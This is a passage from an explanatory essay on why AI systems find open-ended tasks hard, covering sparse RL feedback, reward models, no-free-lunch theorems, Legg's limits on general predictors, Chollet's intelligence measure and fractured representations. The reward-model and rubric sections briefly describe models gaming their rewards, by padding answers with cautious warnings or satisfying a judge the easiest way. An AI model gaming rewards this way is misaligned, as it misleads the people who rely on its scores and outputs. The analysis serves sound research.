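Information theory makes this more precise. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. More generally, finding out that something with probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising result provides more than an expected one. Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p and learns only whether it passed. A pass provides log₂(1/p) bits and a fail provides log₂(1/(1 − p)). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

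H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A system that almost always fails learns a lot from a pass but rarely gets one, and it learns very little from each fail because failure was already likely. The formula is symmetrical, so a system that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt. Pass-or-fail feedback is most informative when the two outcomes are equally likely.

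Showing the learner the answer can provide much more information than telling it whether its attempt was right. If there is one right answer and the learner gave it a probability of 0.001, seeing it provides about 10 bits every time. For the silent lock, reading the combination provides about 20 bits, whereas a failed first attempt provides about 0.0000014 bits.

Training often has a system attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, a group of 32 will contain no successes about 97% of the time. Every attempt then gets the same reward, so the comparison doesn't show what to change. Reinforcement learning therefore struggles to get started on tasks that the system can almost never do.

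### Long tasks and credit assignment

Pretraining on text supplies feedback much more often, because a language model learns from every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. With 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, each one can provide at most about 16 bits of information. The amount falls as the model gets better at predicting, and Ord estimates it at about 3 bits for most of training.

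In pass-or-fail training, a model gets at most one bit of information from each complete attempt. Ord notes that an early version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, he guessed that a 2025 model would use a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, he estimated that the information gained per hour of training falls by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The problem grows with the length of the task. Citing Steve Newman, Ord notes that a system trained on month-long projects would get only one bit a month.

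Longer tasks are also harder to complete. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the attempt. It will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time. The average information gained from learning whether an attempt succeeded drops from 0.95 bits to 0.06, even though each attempt takes five times as long. In most real tasks, a mistake is less likely to ruin the attempt because the system can notice and correct it.

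A single result at the end of a task does not show which steps caused it. Working out which steps did is called credit assignment. Suppose a system makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them pass. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a common form of training, every token gets credit equal to its attempt's reward minus this average, before any rescaling. Tokens in the two successful attempts therefore get 0.75, and tokens in the others get −0.25. A successful attempt may contain a serious mistake that the system later fixed, and training will make that mistake more likely too. This averages out over many attempts, as long as the mistake appears more often in the failures. Averaging works less well on long tasks, because they have more steps to separate and allow fewer attempts in the same time.

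In open-ended work, results usually also depend on causes that have nothing to do with the solver. If a shop's profits fall, the owner may have set prices too high or chosen the wrong stock, but a competitor may also have opened nearby, or the summer may have been wet. The owner cannot rerun the year with different prices to find out whether they were the cause.

### Whether the shortage of bits matters

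Ord said that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Developers can give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per attempt. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is not.

Beren Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, says that reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. He thinks it works this well, despite providing so few bits, because a pass or a fail is entirely about success, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with succeeding at any particular task. As evidence, he says that training a model to predict its own successful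 attempts token by token works less well than rewarding success, even though it provides far more bits. He gives no figures for this comparison.

His explanation also implies that a few well-aimed bits can adjust a model that is already close to doing the task but could never teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore train models on examples that resemble the target task before reinforcement learning begins. For open-ended work, someone would first have to find or write such examples.

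Ord's second argument is about how much computing reinforcement learning needs. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he finds from OpenAI's published results that a 100-fold increase in the computing a model uses to answer brings the same gain as a 10,000-fold increase in computing for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on this are thin. Even if Ord is right, low information per attempt does not fully explain the result. If it made learning take 10,000 times as much computing at every stage, each further tenfold increase in computing should still bring the usual improvement.

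Millidge's reply is convincing for tasks with a good test, but he explicitly assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want. In open-ended work, such a reward is often the hardest part to arrange. A model that needs only a few bits of feedback will also learn quickly from a few wrong bits.

### Reward models, rubrics and reference answers

Where no program can mark an answer, developers use substitutes. The best known is a reward model, which learns to predict what human judges prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, so developers ask people to choose between pairs. The reward model gives every answer a score, r. The standard assumption is that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

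P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a judge will prefer either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the judges' choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward model can therefore learn to predict which of two business plans people prefer without learning whether either would make money.

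Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to get high scores, which causes problems when the scores reward the wrong quality. Liu and colleagues give the example of a person asking a chatbot who the president of South Africa was. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious. This one comparison does not show which of those qualities mattered. If the reward model gives higher scores to cautious answers, the language model can raise its score by adding warnings to everything.

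Thousands of varied comparisons reduce this problem but do not remove it. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its earlier behaviour. A large penalty makes the reward model's mistakes harder to exploit but also leaves less room for real improvement.

Judges can also miss flaws. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that most ordinary household goods, such as keyboards, water bottles and chairs, have flaws that make their owners' lives worse and would be worth paying to fix. Buyers do not notice these flaws, so manufacturers have no incentive to fix them. This is one person's impression and not a survey, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would also affect a reward model. If judges overlook a defect in a research plan, the reward model has no way to learn that it is a defect.

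A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. For a research plan, an expert might give four points for a question that the data could answer, three for a suitable comparison group, two for a realistic budget and one for a discussion of ethics. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria the plan meets. A plan that meets the first and third gets six points out of ten. This score and its breakdown provide more information than a pass or a fail. But a judge can more easily check that a plan mentions a comparison group than that the group is suitable, and a system in training will find the easiest way to satisfy the judge. An expert also cannot list in advance everything that would make a plan good or bad, so a plan could get full marks and still address a question that nobody needs answered.

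The third substitute is a reference answer, written by an expert or taken from a textbook. A judge model can decide whether the system's answer agrees with it, or training can skip the judge and reward reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. Both approaches work well for a question in chemistry or law that has a short, settled answer. For longer work, they have the same weakness as BLEU, because good answers can differ from the reference. A new research problem has no reference answer.

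### People learn from poor feedback too

People also get sparse, late and noisy feedback on open-ended work, and they learn anyway. An architect might complete 40 houses in a career. If each house provided only a pass or a fail, the architect would receive at most 40 bits, which is too little information to learn to design houses from. Since architects do seem to learn from experience, they presumably learn mostly from something other than final results.

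Prior knowledge cannot explain why open-ended work would be harder for language models than for people, because both now start with a great deal of it. It does explain an earlier gap in video games, according to Millidge. Early reinforcement learning systems needed enormous amounts of play to learn simple Atari games that a person can pick up in minutes, because the person already knows how to see and act and needs only a few bits of information to adapt.

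The architect receives much more feedback than the 40 results suggest. The client frowns at a sketch, or the builder calls to say that the staircase doesn't fit. The architect may also look at a drawing and realise that the hall will be dark, before anyone else has seen it. The architect can use each of these to judge whether the work is going well, though none is a verdict on the finished house.

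### An internal sense of progress

In machine learning, the closest equivalent to this sense of progress is a value function, which estimates how much reward a system can expect in the end from its present situation. Writing V(s) for the estimate in situation s, and leaving out any discount for later rewards, the feedback from a single step is

δ = reward received now + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

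Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%. It moves, its opponent replies, and the estimate falls to 45%. The game isn't over, so there is no reward yet, but the change in the estimate gives a δ of −0.15. The program learns immediately that something went wrong and roughly when, which helps with credit assignment. The value function that produces these estimates is also learned. After each step, training moves the earlier estimate towards the later one, so over many games information from the final results reaches the opening moves.

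Byrnes similarly describes discernment as a bit like an "internal loss function", a measure of error that guides learning. If he is right, people have plenty of feedback on open-ended work because they produce much of it themselves, and a machine with an equally good value function could do the same. The objection then does not refute the view that feedback is missing.

The evidence that a value function would help language models is mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a language model gives fine-grained scores that also serve as an estimate of progress on a task. Using these scores as frequent rewards reportedly allowed systems to learn from fewer attempts in robotics and mathematical reasoning, where researchers can usually check the final result. Millidge, however, says that developers have tried value functions in reinforcement learning for language models and that simpler methods do better.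 He suspects that techniques that reduce noise but add systematic error help small systems and damage highly trained ones.

A more basic difficulty is that some tasks have no clear result to correct the value function. A chess program's estimates can be wrong for a while, but the game eventually ends and the result corrects them. Without such a result, the value function might rate a research plan highly just because it looks promising, which is the same fault a reward model has.

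People may also learn poorly without reliable feedback. Byrnes imagines a cynic who says that the fields without it, such as moral philosophy and economics, are exactly the ones that have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but that it goes much too far. If the cynic is right, the objection from human learning is much weaker. If Byrnes is right, human judgement can improve without a final verdict, and a theory of learning has to explain how.

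Consistency may be part of the explanation. A mathematician who derives a contradiction knows something is wrong without asking anyone, and a historian can test a new theory against many documents that nobody collected for that purpose. Language models can do some of this. Byrnes accepts that they give decent answers when asked whether an idea is plausible. In principle, they could generate many ideas, keep the ones they judge best and learn from those. Byrnes cites Quintin Pope, another writer on AI, who says this works only if a system is better at recognising good outputs than at producing them. Byrnes adds that human judges also get better at judging.

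Consistency is not enough, because a set of beliefs can be consistent and false. An architect also cannot learn from consistency alone that a bright hall is better than a dark one. Architects know this partly because they like light themselves, a preference no client had to teach them.

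## The view that no learner is general without built-in assumptions

On a third view, every learner needs built-in assumptions, because data alone never settle what to expect in a new case. Many explanations can fit the same data equally well, and a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of them. An architect who likes light, for example, may assume that clients do too before any client has said so. On this view, people have built suitable biases into systems for narrow tasks, but nobody knows which biases would suit open-ended ones.

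A bias that helps with one family of tasks can mislead on another. Networks for recognising photographs often have a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, since a cat in the corner of a picture is still a cat. That assumption would be a poor one for a spreadsheet of houses, where a 3 in the bedrooms column has little to do with a 3 in the column for distance from the station.

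### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The formal support for this view comes from the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a learner that has to predict whether a bowl of porridge will be tasty. The learner knows whether each bowl is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Suppose these features fully determine the taste, and the learner has tried five kinds and found none of them tasty.

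Each of the other three kinds may be tasty (T) or not (N), so there are eight possibilities. One learner expects more of the same and predicts that none will be tasty. A contrary learner predicts that all three will be.

| True taste of the three untried kinds | Correct if the learner predicts N, N, N | Correct if the learner predicts T, T, T |
|---|---|---|
| N, N, N | 3 | 0 |
| N, N, T | 2 | 1 |
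| N, T, N | 2 | 1 |
| T, N, N | 2 | 1 |
| N, T, T | 1 | 2 |
| T, N, T | 1 | 2 |
| T, T, N | 1 | 2 |
| T, T, T | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both learners average 50%, as does any other learner. Whichever three predictions a learner makes, one of the eight possibilities matches all of them, three match exactly two, three match exactly one, and one matches none. This result does not depend on how the first five bowls tasted, so the average is also 50% across all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds.

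Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, there are as many possible targets (true rules connecting inputs to answers) on which the first makes fewer errors as there are on which the second does. The theorem counts only cases outside the training data, so memorising the examples does not help, and it applies to scores such as right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) noted that under other scores, such as squared error, some algorithms are better than others even without assumptions about the target. For example, if tasty counts as 1 and not tasty as 0, a learner that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while one that always predicts either 0 or 1 averages 0.5 across all possible targets.

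Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem for search. In their setting, a problem f gives a score to each of a finite number of candidates, and an algorithm a tries m different candidates and obtains a list of scores, d. For any two algorithms,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible problem. In other words, across all problems together, any given list of scores is equally likely whichever algorithm did the searching. If the aim is to find the lowest point of a landscape, walking uphill therefore works as well on average as walking downhill.

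In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of problems if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and reshuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. The silent combination lock meets this condition. Reshuffling only changes which combination is correct, and no order of trying combinations beats any other on average. The lock that clicks does not meet the condition, because a click gives information about many untried combinations. Igel and Toussaint add that the classes of problems people face in practice are also unlikely to meet it.

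### What follows from the theorems

The theorems average over every possible labelling with equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the examples a learner has seen provide no information about the next one. Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, described this as a random universe "in which learning is impossible". The theorems therefore do not show that all algorithms are equally good in practice.

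In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) replies that he uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. He also argues that someone who prefers an algorithm must assume not just that the world isn't uniform, but that it departs from uniformity in a way that favours that algorithm. His example is cross-validation, in which a researcher holds back part of the data and chooses the method that predicts it best. Over all possible targets, a researcher who chose the method that predicts it worst would win just as often. No scientist would do this, but Wolpert says that nobody has written down the assumption that rules it out.

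Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. The claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on the uniform average, and they say Wolpert has given no good reason to accept it. They defend a weaker claim, which involves no averaging, that any learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. If the last three bowls are all tasty, for instance, the learner that expects more of the same gets everything wrong and the contrary one gets everything right. Every such learner therefore has a bias that prevents it from learning some things that are learnable. How much this matters depends on whether those situations occur.

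They also point out that many standard algorithms take a model as input as well as data. A model here is the set of rules that the user is willing to consider. Someone who fits a straight line to a graph has decided to consider only straight lines, and the algorithm finds the best one. Given enough data, theory can guarantee that the result will be nearly as good as the best rule in the set, but not that the set contains a good rule.

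This is more relevant to open-ended tasks than the average over all functions is. People choose the set of rules when they prepare a narrow task, but the solver may have to choose it in an open-ended one. The theorems do not prevent a machine from making that choice, but it would need some further bias to do so.

### Legg's argument against a short general learner

None of this rules out a short, elegant algorithm that can learn any pattern the world is likely to contain. The no-free-lunch theorems are weak evidence against one, because they average over functions that nearly all have no pattern. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a more direct argument against it in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered endless sequences of zeros and ones that a computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence, usually called its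 Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

Even so, every predictor has a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Each digit in that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after reading the earlier digits. For example, take a predictor that first guesses 0 and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat. Its sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a simple alternating pattern that it never predicts correctly.

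The program that writes the sequence contains the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take 50, the predictor fails on a sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. In general, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must have a complexity of roughly n bits or more.

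This argument against a short, powerful and general algorithm is stronger than the no free lunch theorems, since it involves no averaging and does not depend on patternless functions. It still applies if we assume the world is simple, because the sequence that defeats a short predictor also has a short description.

A short predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that looks for repetition will eventually learn a sequence that repeats the same million random digits forever. A predictor has to be long when it must learn all sequences up to some level of complexity.

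No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that seems to escape this limit. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to shorter ones, and rapidly learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly use it to help explain modern deep learning, and that two demands of computability on such universal predictors fundamentally conflict. The conflict is that a predictor that a computer can run cannot learn every pattern that a computer can produce. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out this conflict in a critique of Rudolf Carnap.

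Legg himself proved the most important practical limit on his result, which is that the sequences that require a complex predictor are extraordinarily slow to generate. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, takes the first one in a fixed order that matches the data, and uses that program's next digit as its prediction. Like Levin's universal search, this method is impractical. After 40 digits it could need 2^82 steps, which would take a computer that performs a billion steps a second about 150 million years.

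A short general predictor therefore exists for every sequence anyone could realistically compute, but it is far too slow to use. A predictor that is both short and fast fails on some sequence that is nearly as quick to generate, because running the predictor and reversing each guess takes almost no longer than running the predictor alone. Legg points out that the same argument works for measures of complexity that include computing time. Still, most environments do not contain anything that runs a copy of the predictor in order to contradict it, though an opponent at cards or a business rival may try.

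The result also allows for general systems, as long as they contain a lot of information. The program that trains a language model may be short, but the trained model can be very large. The largest version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Most of the information in a trained model comes from its training data. This fits fairly well with Simon's belief that his programs needed a very large memory rather than a new kind of process.

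Legg also proved that mathematics can give only limited help in finding such predictors. Beyond a complexity of around 1,000 bits, a given formal system cannot prove a particular predictor's full power. He concluded that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. If he is right, the field's youth only partly explains why researchers don't know which methods to pursue.

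### One ability or many

If a short and fast algorithm cannot be fully general, general ability may be a collection of specialised skills. People debate whether general intelligence is compact, meaning that a single procedure works in all the areas that matter. If it is, getting better at prediction in one area should help in others. If it isn't, general intelligence is a collection of narrow procedures, and a solver may have none that suits a new kind of problem.

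The human brain provides some evidence for an ensemble. Certain injuries leave people unable to recognise faces, although they can still tell other objects apart, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. But learning also shapes these skills. Six-month-old babies can distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. So a third possibility is a general process that builds specialised skills as they are needed. For example, the process by which a chess player learned openings may also help them learn Go, even though the openings themselves are useless there.

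In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human generality is an illusion. In their account, evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and people think they are general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Walking seems easy to people but is hard for computers, while chess seems hard to people but is easy for computers. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

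Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialised machines partly on the no-free-lunch theorem and partly on limited resources. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost none for each. Training on several tasks can also make a system worse when the tasks compete for the same parameters. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress by concentrating on that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would do as well, unless it contained separate specialised parts.

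They propose a different goal for the field, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this ability could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure success by how quickly the system learns new skills. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

Goldfeder and colleagues also report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which Elon Musk supported. Hassabis says the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

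That is true, but it proves less than it appears to, because nearly all possible functions have no pattern. Nobody could learn them from examples, so failing to learn them is not a form of specialisation. Carlsen is also an awkward example for this view. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, yet people can learn it and a few become very good. People's losses to computers show a limit on how well they can play, not on how many things they can learn.

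The point about finite energy has a similar gap, because it assumes that what a system learns for one task is no use for another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Part of the dispute is about the word "general", which many people would apply to a system that can quickly learn any useful skill. The rest is a factual question about how much structure real tasks share.

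### How much real tasks have in common

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real-world problems share a great deal of structure. At most about one in 500,000 strings of zeros and ones of a given length has a description 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real data sets usually compress by much more than that, so they are very different from random draws from all possibilities. The researchers argue that neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns, and that this is why one kind of network can work in many areas.

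In one experiment, researchers trained networks designed for photographs on tables of data, with tasks such as predicting clicks or airline delays. They turned each row of a table into an image in which every pixel stood for one feature. The networks predicted well even though their built-in assumptions about images were wrong for this data, where neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. Their error on new data was close to a mathematical limit that depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, which suggests that a preference for simplicity accounts for most of their success. A network can therefore perform well despite an unsuitable bias, though one designed for tables might do better still.

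In another experiment, researchers generated number sequences from short formulas made up of addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. GPT-3 might have learned this preference for simple sequences from human writing, so the researchers also tested untrained versions of an earlier model, GPT-2, with random parameters. These also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, so at least some of the preference comes from the design of the network.

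Goldblum and colleagues also think that machines can take over much of the work of matching algorithms to problems. They calculate that a program could choose the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 held-back examples. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error rate on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. But this requires 20,000 labelled examples from the same distribution as the new cases. A person planning a research project usually has no such set of examples and no assurance that new cases will follow the same distribution as old ones.

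Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) had made a similar argument, pointing out that Solomonoff induction escapes the theorems by favouring structured problems, without favouring one class of structured problems over another. Wolpert replies that this assumes a particular distribution of problems, which is consistent with what he proved. He is right about the logic, and Goldblum and colleagues do not deny that learners need a bias. They claim that a single mild bias towards simplicity may be enough for a very wide range of tasks. Their evidence is good, but all of it comes from tasks with fixed inputs and a definite score.

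An algorithm that is simple to describe mathematically can be hard for a neural network to carry out. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation on each input. It therefore cannot carry out many algorithms that have very short descriptions, and on some simple recursive problems it learns shortcuts that fail on new cases. Writing out intermediate steps allows a model to do more computation, but the amount of text it can use at once is still limited.

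The other common reply to the theorems comes from games. AlphaZero used one algorithm to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and its successor MuZero extended the approach to Atari video games without a built-in copy of the rules. However, their developers trained a separate network for each game, which fits the idea of a general process that builds specialised skills. Goldfeder and colleagues add that such methods still succeed by exploiting strong structure in the family of tasks. All these games also have a fixed set of moves and an automatic score, so these results show that one algorithm can cover a variety of narrow tasks.

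### What this explains about open-ended tasks

The theorems are a good reason to be cautious about results from narrow tasks. A system that does well on one set of problems has a bias that suits those problems but may not suit others. Wolpert and Macready therefore warned against generalising from an algorithm's performance on a few sample problems.

But the theorems do not explain why open-ended tasks are harder. They also apply to recognising photographs, which machines do very well. No program beats guessing on average across all possible ways of labelling photographs. Programs succeed on real photographs because these have structure that suits the programs' biases. To explain why designing a house is harder, somebody would have to show that open-ended tasks share less structure or that current systems have the wrong biases for them. Both are plausible, but the theorems do not imply either.

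The mathematics also describes tasks that people have already narrowed. The theorems start with a fixed set of inputs or candidates, a fixed set of possible answers or scores, and a measure of performance. Legg's predictors likewise have a fixed task, which is to predict the next digit. An architect who has not yet decided what counts as a good house has no measure of performance, so the theorems do not apply until that is decided.

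People need biases as much as machines do, and they manage many open-ended tasks reasonably well. So some workable set of assumptions must exist, whether it is one general bias or hundreds of special ones, and only experiments can show what it is. A preference for simplicity is unlikely to be enough. For example, the simplest rule that fits everything a family has said about houses may be that they like the one they grew up in, but an architect who relied on that rule would never show them a different kind of house.

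## The view that present systems learn too little from each experience

A fourth view is that present AI systems learn too little from each experience, and that the fault lies in the learning process itself. One architect sees a client hesitate over a drawing of a dark hall and designs brighter halls from then on, while another hears the same complaint from a dozen families before changing anything. On this view, present AI systems are like the second architect.

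This weakness hardly matters on narrow tasks, because developers can supply millions of chess games or labelled photographs. Open-ended work offers much less to learn from. A research team may plan only one project of a given kind, and the next will differ in important ways. The view about feedback holds that the necessary information never reaches the learner, whereas this view holds that the learner receives it but wastes most of it.

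### Efficiency as a measure of intelligence

Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this idea. He objected to judging systems by their skill, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or by training on unlimited data. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may play well because its programmers did most of the learning.

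He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. Leaving out a weight for how much people value each task, the formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Apart from skill, all the quantities compare amounts of information with the length of a solution, which is the shortest program that does the task well enough. They work as follows:

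- Prior knowledge is the fraction of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant information in the training data that the system does not yet have, added up step by step. If a learner fails to absorb something, it counts again the next time it appears.
- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

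Suppose two learners each start with 20% of a solution. They take a course of ten lessons, each of which contains another 3%. The remaining 50% is not in the course, so they must work it out for themselves. Both end up fully skilled, which counts as 1. The fast learner takes the course once, so its experience is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. The slow learner has to take it ten times. If we assume for simplicity that every lesson still contains 3% that it has not absorbed, its experience is 100 × 0.03 = 3. Their scores are

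fast learner: (1 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0

slow learner: (1 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 3) ≈ 0.16

The two learners would score the same on an exam at the end, but on Chollet's measure the faster one is about six times as intelligent. A system with the whole solution built in would score zero on that measure, because it would have nothing left to generalise.

Chollet also doubted that the simplest rule that fits past data is the best preparation for new cases. Suppose a learner knows that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails if the next case is −0.1 and the right label is "true". A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, though it is longer. Similarly, a ten-year-old who had learned only how to get as many sweets as possible would be badly prepared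 for the rest of life. Chollet argued that the shortest rule discards whatever was not needed in the past, some of which may be useful later.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered it as a guide for research, not as the only correct definition. In practice, he recommended testing people and machines on tasks that are new to them and to the machines' developers, and that require only knowledge both people and machines can be assumed to have.

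### Sutskever's comparison with people

Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI company SSI, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this was their most fundamental problem.

Sutskever gave an example from programming. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. He found it hard to understand how a system could make these mistakes and still do so well on difficult tests.

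Sutskever thinks that narrow practice and poor generalisation together could explain much of the gap between models' test results and their usefulness. In his account, developers use all the text they can get in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning they have to design each exercise, and they may take their ideas from the tests on which they want a new model to score well. This would do little harm if models generalised well, since practice for a test would also help with other work.

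Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorising every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

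Patel asked what the student with 100 hours had been doing beforehand, and Sutskever answered only that such people have "it". The comparison is weak here because a quick student may have learned more of the relevant mathematics at school, in which case counting only the hours of programming practice understates the student's experience. Chollet's formula includes prior knowledge for this reason.

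Sutskever also gave the example of a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice, without anyone scoring each manoeuvre. He said new drivers have their own value function and can correct themselves. But he did not think a better value function would solve the main problem for models. He said a system without one could still do the same things, only more slowly. He suspects that people rely on some further principle of learning, but he declined to explain his ideas about what it might be.

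His argument rests on everyday observations rather than measurements, and the model that kept reintroducing its bug dates from 2025. The argument still draws attention to how much practice went into a high test score, which the score itself doesn't show.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Networks may generalise poorly because of how they store what they learn. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest that standard training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, or internal encodings. A representation is fractured if the network has several unconnected mechanisms for what should be a single idea, such as counting. It is entangled if things that should be separate affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background.

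Fractures would make learning inefficient. If a network uses one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, a better method learned in calculus will not help with physics, and the network has to learn it again from physics examples. Kumar and colleagues expect fractures to do the most harm where examples are scarce, such as at the edges of human knowledge.

The evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. A network receives the position of one pixel and returns that pixel's colour, so running it for every position produces the whole image. Researchers can also show what each artificial neuron does as an image, which lets them see how the network builds up the picture.

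Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program altered the networks behind them to produce the next generation. Visitors had no fixed target and could follow whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same structure as the skull network, gave it random parameters, and trained it to reproduce the picture using stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. Its picture looked identical to the original, but the two networks produced it in very different ways. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the later layers, and separate neurons dealt with features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network seems not to have used the symmetry in any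 of its 12 underlying layers, and the two sides matched only in the final output.

The researchers also varied single parameters in each network. In the Picbreeder network, one parameter made the mouth taller and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes produced meaningless distortions. The Picbreeder network would presumably be a much better starting point for a system that had to draw a new skull. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

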